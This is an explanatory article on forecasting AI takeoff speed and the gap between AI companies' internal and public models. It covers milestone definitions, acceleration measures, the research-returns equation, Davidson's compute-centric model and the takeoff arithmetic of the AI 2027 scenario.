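# Forecasting near-term AI takeoff speed and the gap between internal and public AI capabilities

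## What takeoff speed and the internal–public gap mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems do so much of AI research that AI progress speeds up. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise from then on. Forecasters usually give it as the time between two milestones, such as the day an AI company could hand all its programming to AI and the day some AI far surpasses the best people at nearly every mental task. Governments and companies can respond to each step before the next if that stretch lasts ten years, but mostly cannot if it lasts a few months.

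Researchers inside AI companies often work with models that the public gets months later or never. The internal–public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses internally and the best one the public can use. The gap matters for forecasting because a takeoff would begin with internal models, while most outside measurements cover released ones.

### Dates and speeds

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, and it means little unless the milestone is specified. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi listed the events people have in mind when they talk about timelines. They range from the first AI with a particular skill, to the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of every human.

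Takeoff speed is separate from the date at which AI reaches a given milestone. Suppose Anna and Ben agree that in 2030 AI will be able to take over the coding work of a leading AI company. Anna thinks the automated coders will quickly build better successors, and she expects superintelligence in 2031. Ben expects it in 2038, because he thinks the company will spend years waiting for experiments to finish, since automated coders don't give it more chips to run them on. Anna therefore expects takeoff to last one year, and Ben expects it to last eight. If the coding milestone came in 2028 instead, both would have been wrong about the date, but they would still disagree about takeoff speed.

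Published forecasts split in the same way. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, superintelligence follows automated coding in about a year. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would come within a year of an automated coder and a 60 percent chance that it would come within three. He forecast calendar dates separately.

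Forecasters disagree about whether an earlier takeoff would be faster. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, earlier dates for the coding milestone go with faster takeoffs, partly because some of the same assumptions govern the effects of automation before and after that milestone. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was not sure that this is right. He suggested that a late start might lead to a very fast takeoff because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

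### Compute, software and research taste

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and researchers find algorithms and training methods that get more out of each unit of it. Forecasters multiply training compute by software efficiency and call the product effective compute. If a company triples its training compute and doubles its software efficiency in a year, its effective compute grows sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters can describe each factor's share of progress. A LessWrong post, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, cites two researchers who both put the software share at about 50 percent, but stresses how uncertain the inputs are.

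AI can speed up software progress much sooner than the growth of compute. An AI system can already write code or propose an experiment, but it cannot build a chip factory this year. Most near-term forecasts therefore take the growth of compute as given and estimate how much faster software could improve.

Software research needs labor, from people or AI, and experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas. A company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results, can produce more progress from a fixed supply of experiment compute. The AI Futures Project expects most of any late acceleration to come from taste, because faster coding helps less and less once experiments are the bottleneck.

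### The milestones

The project's milestones follow that division of labor, and most of the forecasts discussed in later sections use them.

An automated coder (AC) is an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The project's model uses a stricter definition, under which AI alone, using 5 percent of the company's compute, would keep the work moving as fast as human coders without AI.

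A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say a company has reached this level roughly when it would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In the project's model, a SAR must qualify as an AC and match the research taste of a staff consisting only of copies of the company's top researcher, while using 1 percent of the company's compute.

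A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, including those unrelated to AI research. An AI passes the model's test if, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

The project defines superintelligence (ASI), a more distant milestone, as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has a good way to measure such a lead, and the project acknowledges that its translation from research skill into general ability is very rough.

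Forecasters measure takeoff from different milestones. Lifland's 30 and 60 percent figures are for the period from AC to superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts takeoff only from SAR onward and treats everything earlier as part of the timeline. A slow passage from AC to SAR would therefore lengthen takeoff by Lifland's definition but not by METR's.

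### Four measures of acceleration

When someone claims that AI has made research "twice as fast", the claim may refer to any of four quantities.

Labor uplift is how many times more productive a worker is with AI help than without it. The software progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithms and training methods improve with AI help than they would without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster capabilities improve with AI help than they would without it. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast as they did two years ago. Without AI help, they would still improve 1.2 times as fast as they did then, because the company now buys chips at a quicker rate. The company's overall acceleration is 2x, and its AI-attributable acceleration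 is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7x.

Each conversion between these measures changes the number a good deal. Let half of progress come from compute growth that AI does not speed up, and let software supply the other half. If AI multiplies the pace of software progress by *m*, then

overall acceleration = 0.5 + 0.5 × *m*.

For an overall acceleration of 1.7x, software must improve 2.4 times as fast as before (*m* = 2.4), because the other half of progress has not sped up. This multiplier depends on software's assumed share of progress, falling to about 2.05 if the share is two thirds and rising to 3.1 if it is one third.

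Getting from software back to labor takes another assumption. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, in which labor and experiment compute count equally. Software progress then grows with the square root of labor, so the labor uplift has to be the square of the software progress multiplier. Applied to the half-and-half example, her rule gives these values:

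| Overall acceleration, all from AI | Software progress multiplier | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |

A company that makes its employees 1.7 times as productive gets about 15 percent more overall speed. To become 1.7 times as fast overall, it would have to make them nearly six times as productive. Cotra argues that the requirement is even higher after some months at a fast pace, because researchers will have used up the easy ideas sooner and each further gain takes more work. In her account, a tenfold uplift is closer to giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes outside than to giving each one nine colleagues.

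The square-root rule is a simplifying assumption, and no one has shown that labor and experiment compute matter equally. But it does explain how large claims about productivity can be consistent with modest claims about progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain based on its staff's estimates, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought 1.6x was closer to the truth. Under the assumptions above, a 4x gain would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and a 1.6x gain would make it 1.13 times as fast.

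Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from what causes the improvement. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute, plausibly explains the change. The same distinction separates two easily confused figures from November 2026. METR estimated an overall acceleration of about 2x at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues used that estimate to derive a 1.7x acceleration attributable to AI.

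### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

We need a scale to tell whether capabilities are rising faster. Ordinary benchmarks are poor scales because models soon score near the top, and scores on the harder tests that replace them aren't comparable to the old scores.

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in skilled-human working time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR pools tasks that range from seconds of a software developer's work to problems on which experts can spend eight hours, and rates each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs. It then runs the models on the tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. Because the horizon is measured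 in human time, a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, it found a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

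The time horizon leaves out work whose success a program cannot easily check, which includes much of what researchers do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and forecasters disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or double ever faster. METR found in its research note that changing this assumption alone could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

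The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It is published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. In a version of the table that runs to October 2025, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 140.6, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, a gain of about 15 points a year. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which it can also use to score models that no outsider has run.

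Points on ECI don't convert directly into work done or research sped up, and an index doesn't measure skills its benchmarks don't test. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR itself cautions that faster growth on such an index might hold only for well-specified tasks a computer can grade, not for messy ones. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, doubting that rapid gains in mathematics and coding imply comparable gains elsewhere. If he is right, an index like ECI could rise quickly while most kinds of work changed little.

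### Measuring the internal–public gap

The gap between internal and public AI capabilities can be measured in months or in capability. The gap in months is the time from a company's first internal use of a model until the public can use one as good. The gap in capability is the difference between the internal model and the public one on some scale at a single moment. A rival can close the gap by releasing a model as good as the company's internal one.

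Epoch AI reports a different gap in both months and points, the one between the best models overall and the best that anyone can download and run. The downloadable models trailed by an average of three months, or around seven points. At a steady 15 points a year, gaining seven points would take nearly six months rather than three. The two averages likely differ because scores jump when a strong model comes out and stay flat in between.

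There is less evidence about internal models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, and the companies' internal models probably had one of 16 hours or more. METR's range for the public figure was 5 to 61 hours, which is far wider than the difference between the two estimates.

When progress speeds up, a gap that stays the same in months grows in ECI points. Suppose a company always releases its models four months after it starts using them. If models improve by 15 ECI points a year, its staff work with models 5 points ahead of the public's. At 30 points a year, the gap is 10 points. To keep it at 5, the company would have to cut the delay to two months.

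Outsiders also see the change late. For the first four months after the pace doubles, the public receives models from before the change, so public scores keep rising at 15 points a year. After two months, the gap has already grown to 7.5 points, but the released models don't show it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford raised this problem in a November 2026 comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He said the recent acceleration is visible only when one counts the companies' unreleased models.

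## Before 2025: From the intelligence explosion to models of research growth

The first arguments about takeoff used no equations or data. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). By 2023 researchers had turned this idea into models that forecast dates.

### Good's argument

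The statistician Irving John Good supplied a mechanism in a paper that some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
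4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make.

Good's last step has a condition, that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

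Step 4 is the weak point. Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition, but they don't establish how long each round of improvement takes. A machine might design a better successor in one year, but that successor might need ten years to improve on itself because the easy improvements are gone. Good's conclusion holds only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, and he offered no reason to think it would.

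### Sudden or gradual

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated the speed of AI takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or less, because an AI that found a few deep insights into its own design could apply them at once. Hanson answered that most innovations are small and spread through trade and imitation, so no one project was likely to outpace the rest of the world.

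If Yudkowsky is right, the economy should stay fairly ordinary until shortly before takeoff, when one system would leave all the others behind. Hanson's view implies that many firms would have AI of similar strength, borrow each other's innovations, and raise output across many industries well before any machine surpasses people at everything.

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy. People call this view "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because the view implies that AI changes the world sooner.

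Christiano also proposed a test of takeoff speed. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent recently. Yudkowsky doubted that the four-year doubling would come first. They debated this at length in late 2021, though even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

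His expectation came from economic history. His earlier post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: 1,000 years up to the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100 and 40 years, and about 20 by 1960. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as the ratio of one doubling time to the next, with 4 or more counting as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow. In the estimates Davidson used, no ratio since 1100 is above 2.7, though there may have been a larger one around the invention of agriculture. Kokotajlo searched the record for such jumps and rejected a candidate after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years, partly because output had been shrinking before that. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, but gave more than a 20 percent chance to one above 8.

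World output is an awkward test, though, because regulation or a shortage of machinery could keep very capable AI from affecting the economy for years. Davidson warns in his report that the economic signs may appear only after dangerous capabilities do. Milestones such as the automated coder avoid this problem because they depend only on what AI can do.

### The research growth equation

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast Good's fourth step as a question about returns: how much further improvement does a given improvement buy? It made no numerical predictions. Economists already had an equation that could, which Charles Jones had proposed in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

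growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *A* is software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips, and *E* is current research effort. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and *θ* (theta) is a constant.

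While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *c* is the fixed stock of chips, then *E* = *c* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Economists call the ratio *λ* ÷ *β* the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI has fully automated research, the growth rate rises as *A* rises if *r* is above 1, so each improvement speeds up the next. If *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

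More intuitively, *r* is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles (exactly that number if *λ* is 1). Suppose *λ* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, each further doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. The second doubling then takes about 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, each further doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long, and the second doubling takes 24 months.

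| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 0.83 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.9 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

In the top row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that, if the doublings continued forever, infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. This is the mathematical form of Good's explosion. Real software would reach some physical limit first, so the result means that progress would be very fast until then. The two middle rows use published estimates of *r* and are hard to tell apart early on. After two doublings, a researcher would see a change of less than two months in either direction.

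The equation also treats thinking as the only input to research, leaving out the compute needed for experiments. Whether the result holds when that compute is scarce became a major dispute in 2025.

### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, we need to know how much research went into a piece of software and how much it improved. Epoch AI found its best data in computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests run on proposed changes. Its estimate of *r* was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little below the threshold, but a 95 percent range would run from about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes the threshold.

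Epoch also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimates for all four were above 1, but none significantly. Each rests on one average growth rate for the software and a count of people publishing in the field, so Epoch gave the chess result more weight. The vision and reinforcement learning figures also differ slightly from what the equation needs, because they measure how efficiently a system learns, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power the finished system needs.

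For the whole United States economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated an *r* of 0.32, and Epoch's replication gave 0.25. Research therefore seems to have much higher returns in software than in most fields. Epoch still concluded that its data were not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. It thought growth could accelerate much more easily if the supply of chips grew too, because *r* could then be below 1.

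Later estimates have stayed around the threshold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for scarce compute and for AI getting smarter over time. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges again include values above and below 1. It argues that the available measures of research input and output are too poor to settle the matter.

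Even with a low *r*, there could be a period of dramatic progress. Forethought distinguishes the initial jump in speed, when a large AI workforce joins the research, from any later acceleration. Its median estimate is that software would improve eight times as fast after the jump as it did in 2020–2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. If *r* were 0.83, progress would then slow from that eightfold pace.

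### From compute to dates

The growth equation gives no dates, because it starts from the day AI has automated research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, Bio Anchors, tried to forecast when AI would become powerful enough to transform the economy. She first estimated the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using biology as a guide because no such system existed to measure. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which is around 10^24 operations over 30 years if a brain does about 10^15 a second. The highest anchor, at around 10^41 operations, is all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolution. Her other anchors lie between these two and depend partly on how long a model must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Getting feedback after a month instead of ten seconds raises the computation required by a factor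 of about 100,000.

She then projected how much computation companies could afford for training. In her report, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys doubles every two and a half years, and algorithms improve at a similar pace. Spending on the largest training run climbs to about $200 billion and then grows by 3 percent a year. The forecast for any year is the probability that the computation companies can afford exceeds the amount required. The biggest assumption is that enough computation would produce transformative AI without a new kind of algorithm. She also assumed that research would continue at its usual pace, with no speedup from AI that could do half of a researcher's work.

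Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added that missing effect. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He modeled takeoff in terms of the distance between these two capability levels and the speed at which AI crosses it.

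The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times, but he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He had little evidence to go on. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be needed, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100.

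To estimate the speed, he added up the growth in spending, hardware and software. Without any help from AI, these would multiply effective compute by ten about every two years, so crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. A more careful version of the estimate, with more bottlenecks, gave twelve years.

He then assumed that AI does part of the research. If AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Companies can also run far more AI workers than they ever had people. This can multiply output by up to four again, but no more, because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. Including such effects shortened the twelve years to five.

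Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff was about three years, and 80 percent of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors with the same training requirements. Most of the difference came from AI speeding up research and the economy before full automation. He expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation. His model uses an *r* of 1.25 for software, which he derived from an estimate of past spending that he called shaky.

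Christiano could be right that AI improves gradually, and governments might still have only three years between the first large effects and the last. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Davidson also gave about a 6 percent chance to a substantial, sudden jump around the human level.

His model also helps answer whether an earlier takeoff would be faster. If full automation needs less training than expected, it arrives sooner and the gap tends to be smaller, so early takeoffs are usually fast. But if the amount of training needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means partly capable AI appears earlier and has longer to help with the research. Full automation then comes sooner, after a slower takeoff.

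The training requirement is the most important input, and nobody can measure it yet. Davidson's median was 10^36 operations. When he reran the model with a median of about 10^31, full automation moved from 2043 to 2034, while the median takeoff changed less in absolute terms, from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Both versions assume that capabilities improve smoothly with effective compute, that companies put AI to use without delay, and that investment surges once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks. Neither version accounts for the supply of training data. In his personal forecast, Davidson kept the median at three years but widened the 80 percent range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

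Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can automate. The main difference is that Davidson assumed how fast investment would rise, while GATE calculates how much forward-looking investors would choose to spend, given what automation would earn them and what it costs to expand quickly. Automation then raises output, which pays for more chips and research. GATE is more useful for studying growth and investment than for predicting when a milestone will arrive, because users still have to supply the amount of compute that full automation needs. It also assumes that investors can see the payoff in advance, which real investors can't.

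### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Models like these produce curves, and it can be hard to picture the events behind them. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo tried another method in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". He described what he expected to happen in AI in each of the next five years, with each year's events following from those of the year before.

In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviewed Kokotajlo's post and found most of it right. He had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. His clear mistake was predicting a flood of AI-generated propaganda, which did not arrive.

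This is an impressive record, but the blogger who judged it was not independent, having helped write AI 2027. The review also came too early to cover the scenario's last year and a half. The post tested only Kokotajlo's ability to extend trends in a period when people did nearly all AI research. It ended before the point where AI speeds up its own development, so its success is weak evidence about *r* or the length of a takeoff.

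Kokotajlo had promised in the post to write a sequel about 2027 and later years. OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and he returned to the sequel only after leaving the company in 2024.

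## April 2025: The AI 2027 scenario and how it calculated takeoff

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the sequel, *AI 2027*, on April 3, 2025. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and the dates below come from the race ending.

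### What the scenario predicted

Most of the story's claims about AI are specific enough to check:

| Date | OpenBrain's best model | What it can do | Software progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments, but has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3x |
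| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, and much faster | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Leaves most of OpenBrain's human staff with nothing useful to add | 10x |
| August–September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 25x to 50x |
| December 2027 | Agent-4's successors | Far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000x |

The multipliers apply only to software progress, which AI 2027 assumes accounts for half of ordinary AI progress. The 10x multiplier in June 2027 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast as normal.

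AI 2027 predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be unreliable and would score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It predicted that agents would score 80 percent on OSWorld in early 2026, about the level of a skilled non-expert.

The compute figures come from another supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5 percent to as much as 20 percent, which would give it 40 times as much compute. OpenBrain uses about 4 × 10^27 operations to train Agent-1 and 2 × 10^28 to train Agent-2, the latter a thousand times as many as GPT-4 took. Dean called his estimates of chip production and ownership informed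 forecasts, but described his account of how OpenBrain divides its chips among uses as a best guess.

In his supplement, OpenBrain's annual revenue grows from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. He extrapolated from OpenAI's growth between 2023 and 2024 and assumed that growth would gradually slow. The dashboard on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website gives $35 billion for 2026 instead, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose between the two figures.

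### Why March 2027

AI 2027 estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend. It started from 30 minutes in early 2025 and assumed that the first doubling would take four months and each later doubling 15 percent less time than the one before. It estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a little over a year at an 80 percent success rate. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 12 doublings from half an hour. If each doubling is 15 percent faster than the last, 12 doublings take about 23 months and end in early 2027. If each takes four months, they take four years and end in 2029.

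AI 2027 gave several reasons for expecting the doublings to speed up. It argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It also predicted that AI would do part of the research, and the horizon had already grown faster since 2024 than before. But it had no direct evidence for the 15 percent figure.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for all this to happen, though many readers took it as the date by which they expected it. Their individual medians for the superhuman coder were later, ranging from 2028 to 2030. A median can fall after the most likely year because the milestone could not come much earlier than 2027 but could come decades later. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback and lowered his probability for 2027, according to an update to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines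 Forecast*.

A superhuman coder arriving in 2029 would contradict the AI 2027 story but not the authors' forecast. It also wouldn't refute their estimate of takeoff speed, which they calculated by assuming the coder arrives in March 2027.

### The takeoff calculation

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divided takeoff into three gaps between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder (SC) finishes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. Using 5 percent of its compute, the company can run 30 of them for every human researcher it has. This is a stricter milestone than the automated coder that the project adopted later.
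- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is ahead of a SAR by twice the distance between an AI as good as the company's median researcher and a SAR.
- Superintelligence (ASI) has a comparable lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

For each gap, AI 2027 first estimated how long people would need to cross it with no AI help and a fixed stock of chips. It then shortened that time using the software progress multiplier, which rises as the company crosses the gap.

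Let *H* be the human-only time, and let *p* be the share of that work already done, from 0 to 1. If the multiplier is *a* at the first milestone and *b* at the second, and grows exponentially in between, its value at any point is

*m*(*p*) = *a* × (*b* ÷ *a*)^*p*

A small slice of the work that would take people *H* d*p* years takes *H* d*p* ÷ *m*(*p*) years of calendar time. Adding up the slices gives the calendar time *T* for the whole gap:

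*T* = ∫₀¹ *H* ÷ *m*(*p*) d*p* = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

For the first gap, from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a human-only time of 4 years and a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25. So

*T* = 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 = 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years,

or 4.8 months. At a constant 5x, the same work would take nearly ten months. Their own median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because they gave a 15 percent chance that the first SC would already be a SAR and the gap would take no time at all.

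The formula gives these results for all three gaps:

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time | Multipliers halved, or human-only time doubled | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 7.1 months | 14 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 8 months |
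| Total | 118 years | | 10 months | 21 months | 41 months |

Halving every multiplier has the same effect as doubling the human-only time. If both estimates are too optimistic by a factor of two, takeoff lasts almost three and a half years instead of ten months.

The multiplier at the start of a gap matters more than the one at the end, because progress is slowest at the start. Halving the SC's multiplier from 5 to 2.5, with the SAR's still at 25, makes the first gap 7.5 months long. Halving the SAR's multiplier instead makes it 6.3 months long.

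In the calculation, OpenBrain does 118 years of human research in less than a year only because the multiplier keeps rising. If it stayed at 5, the same research would take about 24 years. From each gap to the next, the time humans alone would need grows about fivefold, while the average multiplier grows six- to ninefold. The multiplier's faster growth meets the condition for Good's intelligence explosion, but only because of the numbers Kokotajlo and Lifland chose.

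They also ran a simulation that drew the human-only times at random from wide ranges. Its median date for superintelligence was April 2028, about 13 months after the SC, and its 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The simulated total is longer than the sum of the three medians because one very slow gap can delay everything, while a very fast one saves only a few months. The story puts superintelligence in December 2027 because they had fixed its dates before they finished adjusting the forecast.

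Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation kept the multipliers fixed. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave median estimates of about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the supplement.

### The human-only times

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first gap by imagining what the first SC might lack. They gave a 15 percent chance that it would lack nothing, and a 25 percent chance that it would need only new training tasks that taught the missing skills, which they thought would take people about two years. They gave a 30 percent chance that those tasks would need so much compute that the company would first have to find more efficient algorithms. They gave the remaining 30 percent to a scientific problem, such as an AI that needs far more data than a human scientist to learn something. Judging by the pace of AI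 research over the previous decade, they thought such a problem would take years but not decades to solve. They guessed about five years for either of the last two cases.

They extrapolated the second gap from earlier progress, in three steps:

1. Reaching an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher takes a total of about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace.
2. Going from there to a SAR takes people another 5 years, so the total grows from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5.
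3. A SIAR is two steps of the same size beyond a SAR. If each multiplies the total by 1.5 again, it reaches 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. The gap is therefore 34 − 15 = 19 years.

The result depends heavily on the 5 years in the second step. If that step took 10 years, the total would double each time, the gap to a SIAR would be 60 years of human work, and OpenBrain would need 11 months instead of 3.6 to cross it.

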